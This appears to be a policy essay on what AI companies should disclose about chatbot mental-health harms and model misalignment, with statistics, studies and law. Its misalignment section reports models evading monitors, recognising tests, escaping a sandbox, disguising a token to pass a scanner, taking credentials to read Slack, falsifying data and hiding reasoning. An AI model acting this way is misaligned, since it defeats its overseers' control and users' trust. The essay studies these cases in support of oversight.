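OpenAI also reported that a model update had cut unsatisfactory responses to suicidal users by an estimated 65%, but not how common such responses had been. Their share could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, for example, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI did publish absolute scores from its tests, in which the new model gave a satisfactory response in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. But it had chosen those conversations for their difficulty, so the score doesn't show how often the model fails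 in ordinary use.

### Why one percentage is hard to read

Suppose 0.07% of users are affected, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, 700 are affected and the detector finds 630. It also flags 999 of the 999,300 unaffected users. The company would report 1,629 people, or 0.16% of its users, more than twice the true share. About six in ten would be false alarms.

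OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it accepts some false alarms in order to catch enough real cases, but it doesn't publish the error rates. If it did, anyone could work back from the flagged share to the true one:

true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here r is the share of affected users that the detector finds, and f is the share of other users that it wrongly flags. OpenAI doesn't say whether its 0.07% is simply the share of users its system flagged or an estimate it has already corrected. If it is the flagged share, very different numbers of people could lie behind it:

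| Affected users found (r) | Others wrongly flagged (f) | True share | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 180,000 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.07% | 530,000 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 960,000 |

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, points out that long conversations produce more false alarms when a single message is enough to flag the whole conversation. For the same reason, heavy users would look more troubled than light users even if they were equally well. If each message has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, someone who sends 10 messages a week has a 0.01% chance of being falsely flagged that week, and someone who sends 500 has a 0.5% chance.

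A developer should therefore publish r and f, with their ranges of uncertainty, alongside every figure of this kind, for users as well as for messages. It should report them separately for teenagers and for each major language, since a detector that works well on English-speaking adults may miss a distressed 14-year-old writing in Portuguese.

Clinicians can estimate false alarms from a sample of flagged conversations, but missed cases are much harder to find. In the example above, only about one unflagged user in 14,000 is a missed case, so reading at random would find almost none. Focusing on users whom the detector nearly flagged would work better. Clinicians also disagree. When OpenAI asked them to judge whether a model's response was acceptable, they agreed 71–77% of the time, and judging whether a user is manic from a few messages is unlikely to be easier.

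### Distress and its causes

Even a perfect count of distressed users wouldn't show that ChatGPT had harmed them, because many people are already unwell when they turn to a chatbot. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that almost half of severely distressed adults who use generative AI go to it for help. A chatbot that comforted such people well might attract more of them, and its developer would then report a higher share of distressed users.

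The share is also hard to compare with the rate in the general population. The US government's 2023 survey on drug use and health estimated that 1.4% of adults had made a suicide plan in the previous year, whereas OpenAI's 0.15% covers a single week. If the same people appear in it every week, the yearly share is also 0.15%, but if different people appear each time, it is nearly 8%. Publishing a yearly share would show which figure is closer to the truth.

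To learn whether a chatbot causes distress, researchers need to compare users who are otherwise alike. A developer could release a new model to randomly chosen users a month before the rest and see whether signs of distress differ between the two groups. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. Requiring this would make such a study slower and less representative.

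OpenAI first ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, focusing on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, and received 4,076 replies to a survey. Most people rarely showed emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, but a few did so in over half their conversations. OpenAI and MIT then recruited 2,539 people for a 28-day trial, which 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or anything they chose. Everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

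By the end, participants were on average less lonely but also spent less time with other people. Those who used ChatGPT the most were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence on it. The trial can't show how people would have fared without a chatbot, because every group had one. Participants also chose how long to use it beyond five minutes, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

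*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

Loneliness in the 14-day group fell by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group. This is a small change, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The 14-day group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Giving up AI had no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing.

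These results warrant caution, partly because participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because those who abstained for two weeks earned an $80 bonus and the others earned less than $6. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout. The study also included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, and those who depend on it most may have refused.

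About 84% of participants in the experiment used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics involved relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. If AI makes people lonelier by removing small exchanges like these, a detector for emotional conversations will miss the effect.

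Studies of chatbots as companions have mixed results:

- Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, compared AI that sought a relationship with the user with AI that avoided one. The first kind briefly improved people's mood, but after a month it had made no discernible difference to their emotional or social health.
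- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games turned out to be more habit-forming.
- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less interaction with other people. That doesn't prove the companion was the cause, because people whose lives were getting worse may have been more likely to keep using one.

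We can't learn much about psychosis or suicide from any of these trials. At OpenAI's rate, a study of 1,000 people would on average include fewer than one person a week with signs of psychosis or mania. Only the developers have enough users to study harms this rare, which is probably the strongest argument for making them publish what they find.

### Adler's quarterly reports

Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, responded to the company's figures in a New York Times essay that DT Next's *Moral hazard* republished. He called the figures a small step and complained that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons needed to show whether anything had improved. He wants AI companies to publish regular reports on mental health risks, "perhaps quarterly", as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do with other safety data.

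Earlier figures would especially help in judging changes to a product. In spring 2025, as Adler recounts, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced some users' delusions. If signs of psychosis rose after its release and fell after its withdrawal, that version would be a likely cause. OpenAI could still run its current detector over whatever conversations it kept from those months. OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its definitions will change. Applying the new definitions to old records would largely solve that problem.

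OpenAI doesn't seem to have directly answered Adler's request for data on what happens to real users, but it has continued to publish test results. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the company said in 2026 that its newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. Outside researchers also found improvements.

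OpenAI could clearly publish these figures on a regular schedule, because it already does so with data that reflects better on it. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) breaks down one quarter's growth by country and by users' estimated age and gender. The company could add a row for each of the three problems.

In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager paused or ended the chat within five minutes. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) reports that more than 80% of teenagers with sessions of over three hours had made at least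 one request related to learning.

This is real deployment data on a subject parents care about, but the choice of figures favours the company. Averages can hide heavy use by a few people. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) describes a study that measured AI use on young people's devices. Users averaged 2.37 minutes a day, but the median was 0.18 minutes, about 11 seconds, so a small group accounted for most of the time. Even 2% of ten million teenagers would be 200,000. And a teenager who asks one homework question in three hours hasn't necessarily spent that time studying.

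The figure for break reminders has no baseline. Many chats would have ended in the next five minutes without a reminder. OpenAI could find out how many by showing the reminder at a randomly chosen time and checking how often chats ended before it appeared.

On the day OpenAI released its report, the non-profit Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra restrictions that OpenAI launched in August. Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with the chatbot. ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all, and didn't reliably suggest a crisis line. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours and that much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough, but none produced a timely alert.

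OpenAI's records could settle most of this argument, because they should show how long after a worrying message each alert reached a parent. A quarterly report could include the median delay and the share of alerts that took over an hour. The table lists other data such a report might contain.

| Worry | What to publish | What a reader needs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts | Weekly and yearly shares of users | The detector's error rates, and old data recounted under any new definition |
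| Poor responses | The share of these users who received one | Clinicians' ratings of a random sample of real responses |
| Dependence | Hours of use for the median user and the heaviest 1%, by age | How the developer estimates age |
| Parental alerts | The share sent within an hour | An estimate of how many worrying conversations triggered no alert |

### What the law and the courts bring out

California will soon require a small part of this. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. From July 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual count of crisis referrals, which the office will post online. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

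The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose 1,000 users of each of two chatbots express suicidal thoughts, and one operator refers 900 of them to a crisis line while the other refers 300. The second operator did not refer 700 people who needed it, but its lower number may look reassuring. SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thinking, but not to publish how many cases they find, how many users they have or how often their detector is wrong.

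An earlier version of the bill was more useful. It would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to undergo regular independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis. The legislature dropped all three requirements. Data on how often the chatbot raised suicide would have been especially valuable because it describes the product's behaviour, not just the state of its users.

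It is also unclear which companies the law covers. It defines a covered chatbot by what the chatbot can do, and ChatGPT probably meets that definition. But a later California Legislature analysis contrasts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions, and OpenAI could cite that contrast to argue that it is exempt. Covered companies must send users they know are minors a reminder to take a break at least once every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

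The federal government has asked for much more, but in private. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers, before and after release. It also asked how they make money from users' attention and how they develop their characters. The FTC used a power meant for general studies, not for building a case against a particular company. Staff often take years to collect the answers and get approval for a public report (DLA Piper, 2025), so the products may no longer exist by the time parents can read about them.

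Lawsuits have produced the most detailed information. By October 2026, families had filed at least 13 over alleged harm from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, according to Digital Trends. One of them revealed that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm. Product changes have also followed the lawsuits. *Nearly a third of American teens interact with AI chatbots daily* (Duffy, 2025) reported that OpenAI had announced parental controls and age restrictions, and that Character.AI had stopped letting teenagers hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

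Journalists have found cases that never reached a court. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had tuned the chatbot so that people would use it more.

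Individual cases can show how a conversation went wrong and what the company knew at the time, but not how often this happens. They also can't show how often a chatbot persuades someone to seek help, because those conversations don't lead to lawsuits. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames the companies' secrecy for much of what clinicians and policymakers still don't know.

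### Watching people who want privacy

Some people tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025, had discussed her despair with ChatGPT for months. Her therapist didn't know she was suicidal, NPR reports, and her parents learned of the conversations months after her death, when a friend looked on her laptop. People like her might say less if they thought a company was studying them, and they could be left with no outlet.

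Developers can reply that they already scan conversations for signs of suicide so that the chatbot can respond safely, and that counting the results adds little intrusion on privacy. Nobody has to read the conversations to produce a count. Phang and colleagues had software label conversations and kept only the labels. The techniques that protect other usage data would also protect these totals. SB 243 bars operators from including personal information in their reports.

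This reply is convincing for suicidal thoughts but less so for loneliness or emotional attachment. A company that flags a suicidal user can offer a crisis line, but one that builds a loneliness detector just to publish a statistic creates a sensitive record about millions of people without helping them. Phang and colleagues linked their labels to internal user identifiers so that they could follow people over time. An advertiser, an insurer or a divorce lawyer might want records like these. A disclosure rule could forbid any other use of such labels and require companies to delete them after counting them.

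What the company does with a flag also matters to users. In 2025 OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. But Fortune (2025) reported that Altman said ChatGPT would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy, and that the company planned to treat anyone whose age it couldn't confirm as under 18 unless they proved otherwise. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company now moves people to the teen version automatically if its system estimates that they are under 18. To produce separate figures for teenagers, OpenAI therefore has to estimate adults' ages too.

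Measuring the detector's errors is the hardest part to reconcile with privacy, because clinicians have to read some real conversations. They could ask for volunteers, as Zhao and colleagues did when they collected participants' chat histories. But people having a psychotic episode are unlikely to volunteer and may not be able to give meaningful consent. The published error rates would then be least reliable for the users who most need the detector.

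## What could developers publish about misalignment?

Almost everything developers publish about misalignment comes from tests, and AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Developers have published very little about how often their models do something unauthorised or deceptive in ordinary work.

### System cards and Risk Reports

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the alignment section of its system card includes many quantitative results. In several tests, OpenAI gave Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tasks that were easier to finish by breaking a rule. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, added a simulated research project about the welfare of AI models. The table shows some results from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

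| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety check that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning, such as "access denied" | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy server during a very hard hacking challenge | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels (Apollo's test) | 36% | 0.17% |

These figures are useful for comparing the two models. OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned the answers in training. But OpenAI deliberately chose difficult situations, so the 19% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use.

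Other findings come without numbers. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI writes that the model "can sometimes evade our internal monitors" when someone asks it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, but does not say how often this happens.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month. Its main alignment test is an automated audit of roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reported the best scores of any model so far and called Opus 5.5 "much less likely than recent models" to exceed its boundaries or take actions that are hard to reverse. Readers can't tell from these comparisons how often the model still fails, just as they can't tell from OpenAI's 65% cut in poor responses to suicidal users.

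Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover the whole company rather than one model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice version, and Anthropic introduced the regular series with its revised Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. A new report comes out every three to six months, and the August edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

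The main conclusion about misalignment in these reports is a verbal rating. Bowman and his co-authors called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, after assessing the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It kept that rating in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

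Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a worse risk rating than before. But readers can't tell whether the company thinks the risk rose by 10% or tenfold, and another developer may use "low" to mean a different level of risk.

### What 10,000 clean tests can rule out

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test sessions and the model never deceives anyone. If the model deceives people in a share p of all sessions, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no deception in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

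(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 test sessions without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million real sessions. To lower that limit to 100 failures, the developer would need three million test sessions without a failure.

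In Apollo's test of Astra, for example, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs where the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. That is a good result, but it is compatible with a true rate of 0.015%, or 15,000 cases in 100 million runs.

Even these limits hold only if real sessions resemble the tests, and small differences can matter a lot. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as attacks on open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, a rate about thirty times lower. Real users' instructions vary widely and are often careless, so neither rate would be a good forecast for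 ordinary use.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train two OpenAI models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or withholding information (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers manipulated that reasoning, the models acted covertly less often if made aware of the test and more often if made unaware of it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

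Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same high reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's maximum setting. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and it concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

This also weakens the rule of three. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 41% of them, only about 5,900 of the 10,000 clean sessions are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The limit rises from 0.03% to 0.05%, or about 50,000 failures in 100 million sessions. It could be higher still, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

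Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In the hacking challenges, Astra often reasoned that the targets might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes to be fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But the institute points out that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

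### Rates from real work

OpenAI has partly addressed this problem by testing models on real tasks. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent, and kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn. Astra and Sol each produced a new final turn, while another model simulated the responses from their software tools. A monitor graded any misaligned behaviour from 1 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without asking.

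Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%), a difference too large to be explained by chance. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked it to find out why duplicate notifications were appearing. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI also reported that Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, although most other kinds of misbehaviour were less common in Astra.

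This is probably the best published estimate of how often a frontier model oversteps in ordinary work. It comes with a task count, a definition of severity and examples. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. But the simulation wasn't perfectly convincing, as Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from a mix of models. OpenAI's engineers also use agents differently than its customers do.

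A developer could publish the same kind of figure from actual use, without the simulation. Four numbers would make it much more informative:

- The rate of unauthorised or deceptive actions per task, at each level of severity.
- The share of cases found by an automatic monitor, by the user, by staff or by a victim.
- The share of cases that the monitor missed and a later audit found.
- The share of all agent activity that the company monitors.

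OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) shows why such figures are needed. It describes failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed and that appeared during internal use of an unreleased model. The model was built to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Staff told it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack. The experiment's own instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them there. In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together when it needed them.

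OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that checks whole sessions rather than single actions. OpenAI then re-ran a "small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. This was the right kind of audit, but OpenAI didn't publish how many actions the safeguards caught or missed.

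OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring internal access to one model several weeks earlier. It published this on 20 July, the day it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The statement covered only that model's internal use, so it may well have been true, but it would have misled anyone who took it to describe OpenAI's agents in general.

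Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from many more people. The company analysed millions of interactions with agents, in Claude Code and through its API, to learn how much freedom people give agents and how risky the agents' actions are. Unsupervised work in the longest Claude Code sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, according to a summary of the same title. Users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and did so more often as they gained experience.

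Those figures show how often an agent could misbehave unnoticed, not how often it does. An agent can take a risky action because its user asked for it, or quietly exceed its instructions in a low-risk task. But the study shows that a developer can examine agents' real work on a large scale and publish the results. Anthropic could use the same method to count the sessions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised.

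### Inside the companies

The public knows least about internal deployment. Agents inside a company often have access to valuable code and computers, and there are no customers to complain when an agent oversteps. California receives confidential summaries of these risks, but the public depends on what companies choose to disclose.

Anthropic revealed in its August Risk Report that it had an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report also covers a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Outsiders would probably never have heard of either incident without Anthropic's report.

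The public version also has gaps. Anthropic included Claude's criticisms of the report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes them. One was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative about model alignment. Claude thought the company could have published a less specific version, and Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

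Anthropic says it removes text that would help people misuse its models, or that would reveal commercial information without enough public benefit. Both are reasonable grounds, but the company decides for itself how much the public would benefit. A full account of the incident might have been dangerous to publish, but the company could probably have safely disclosed the incident's date, its severity and how it was discovered.

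Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, describes how the company monitors its own use of Claude. The methods include automatic checks of Claude Code sessions after they finish, checks on proposed changes to shared code, and what employees notice as they work. That last method gets weaker as employees become less involved. Anthropic's autonomy study found that the average number of human interventions in an internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

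A company can also be wrong about how much it monitors. One commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. The gap concerned misuse rather than misalignment, but a monitor for misaligned agents could fail in the same way. Companies should therefore base published monitoring figures on a count of the sessions the monitor processed, not on their policies.

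### How much AI research AI does

Internal use matters even more when models help build their successors. A misaligned model that writes training code or evaluates another model could pass on a fault. If AI also speeds up research, people have less time to find the fault before the next model is built.

Anthropic voluntarily publishes some information about this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed. In September it again found no sustained doubling. METR (2026) examined the same question before the release of Opus 5.5, using five tasks and ten business days of access. Anthropic considers the results consistent with its own. METR did not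 assess the model's alignment.

These measures are hard to interpret. Claude's share of the code doesn't show who decided what to build or whether anyone checked the code. To measure a speed-up, the company has to estimate how fast its staff would have worked without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic's best tests of research ability no longer help much, because its models already score close to the maximum. Some other evidence is private. Anthropic supplied unpublished results from its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined the February report.

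The October proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which DiMolfetta reported, would require this kind of disclosure. That should help officials judge how quickly the next model might arrive, but they would learn little about misalignment from speed alone. To assess misalignment, they would have more use for data on what share of changes to training and monitoring code no person had reviewed, how many agents could start a training run or alter their own monitoring, and how often agents exceeded their permissions. A company could report all three without revealing the subject of its research.

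### Why careful companies look worse

Counts of misaligned actions have the same weakness as counts of incidents, because they depend on how hard a company looks. If each company's agents take 1,000 unauthorised actions in a million tasks, the company that looks harder will find more of them and publish a higher count, even though the true numbers are equal.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
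| Share of tasks monitored | 100% | 20% |
| Share of unauthorised actions caught in those tasks | 80% | 50% |
| Published count | 800 | 100 |
| Count ÷ (share monitored × share caught) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Company B looks eight times safer because it monitors less and has a worse detector. If both companies published the first two rows beside the count, anyone could work out that their agents behave equally badly. The calculation assumes that Company B monitors a random fifth of its tasks and that neither company has false alarms, so both would also have to publish how they choose what to monitor and how often their flags are wrong.

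The same thing can happen within one company. OpenAI used to monitor its employees' Codex use and many of its training runs. It now monitors all of Astra's tool use, inside and outside the company, and tracks 11 categories of misalignment, up from 6. Both changes would raise a published count even if the models behaved the same.

The share of cases caught is the hardest of these figures to estimate. A company can plant known examples of misbehaviour and see how many its monitor flags, but it can only plant kinds that somebody has thought of. It could also use biologists' method for counting fish. Suppose one monitor reads only an agent's actions and finds 60 cases, a second reads only its written reasoning and finds 50, and 30 cases appear on both lists. The second monitor caught half of the first one's cases. If its 50 cases are also half of all the cases, the total is about 100. Together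 the monitors found 80 different cases, so they probably missed about 20.

This works only if cases that are hard for one monitor to spot aren't also hard for the other. A model that hid its intentions well would escape both, making the estimate too low. This problem may be growing. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. Transformer reports that Astra could solve, without writing down any reasoning, mathematical problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend. A company could monitor every session and still miss a growing share of the cases, and its published count would fall.

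Companies would also need common definitions. One of the "low-severity" actions that OpenAI's safeguards missed in July was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it could run, but another company might reasonably have graded it as serious because only luck prevented the damage. OpenAI's level 3 also depends on what a reasonable user would object to, and a user who badly wants a result may not mind if an agent breaks into someone else's server to get it. A list of observable actions, like the one LawAI proposed for incident reports, would leave less to judgement. It could include using a credential that nobody had provided, switching off a monitor, leaving a sandbox, and falsely claiming to have finished work. Companies would also count failed attempts, in a separate column.

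Developers should keep some details of their monitoring private. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote much less when it was told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result. Developers could safely publish the share of cases their monitors miss, but describing those cases might teach later models how to avoid being caught.

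## Are disclosures accurate, and do they change what companies do?

It is easy to check whether a company has published a document, but much harder to check whether the document is true or changed what the company did. Most research on AI companies so far covers only whether they published. Restaurants, surgeons and chemical plants have had to disclose information for much longer, so they provide better evidence about accuracy and effects on behavior.

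### The Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index three times since 2023. It scores each company out of 100, with one point for each indicator the company satisfies, such as disclosing how much computing power it used to train its main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest results alongside the earlier ones.

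| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies wrote for the index | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' own searches for six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. When the researchers asked companies to fill in a report, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. A request and a public ranking were apparently enough to get some disclosure without a law.

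The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers rewrote the indicators, added several on usage data, made others harder to meet, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Six companies scored lower than in 2024, losing 93 points between them. Meta and Mistral accounted for 66 of those points, OpenAI for 14 and Anthropic for 5.

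The gap between companies has also grown. In 2023 the lowest score was 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and the highest was 54. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one. Companies disclosed least about subjects such as training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release.

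The index gives companies credit for answering without checking whether their answers are true. A legal duty to disclose does not guarantee a useful answer either. California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents when the law took effect, but Google used one brief statement to cover all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

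### Safety frameworks that change quietly

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested whether readers can tell from a company's own account what has changed in its safety framework. Zhu collected the frameworks of all twelve developers that have published one, then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as silent if the company's changelog or announcement didn't identify it.

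Under the strict definition, which excludes partial announcements, 64% of material changes were silent. Counting partial announcements as disclosure lowers the figure to 30%, but such an announcement might name a group of commitments without saying whether they became stronger or weaker. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, and 70% of these were silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment. On nine occasions, a company replaced a file with a different text but kept the same web address or version label.

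Companies differ a lot in how they disclose changes to their safety policies. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

These figures need some caution because Zhu worked alone and used a Claude model for the first round of coding, and the reliability checks also relied on models. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, and this review mostly reclassified changes from silent to partially announced. The three-quarters figure also excludes new commitments, so it doesn't prove that the frameworks became weaker overall.

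The study also doesn't test compliance with SB 53. The law requires a justification, and a company can honestly explain why it rewrote a framework without listing what it removed. Zhu wants the law to require a list of changes as well. This would take almost no work, since any word processor can compare two versions of a document.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that the company hadn't put them in place.

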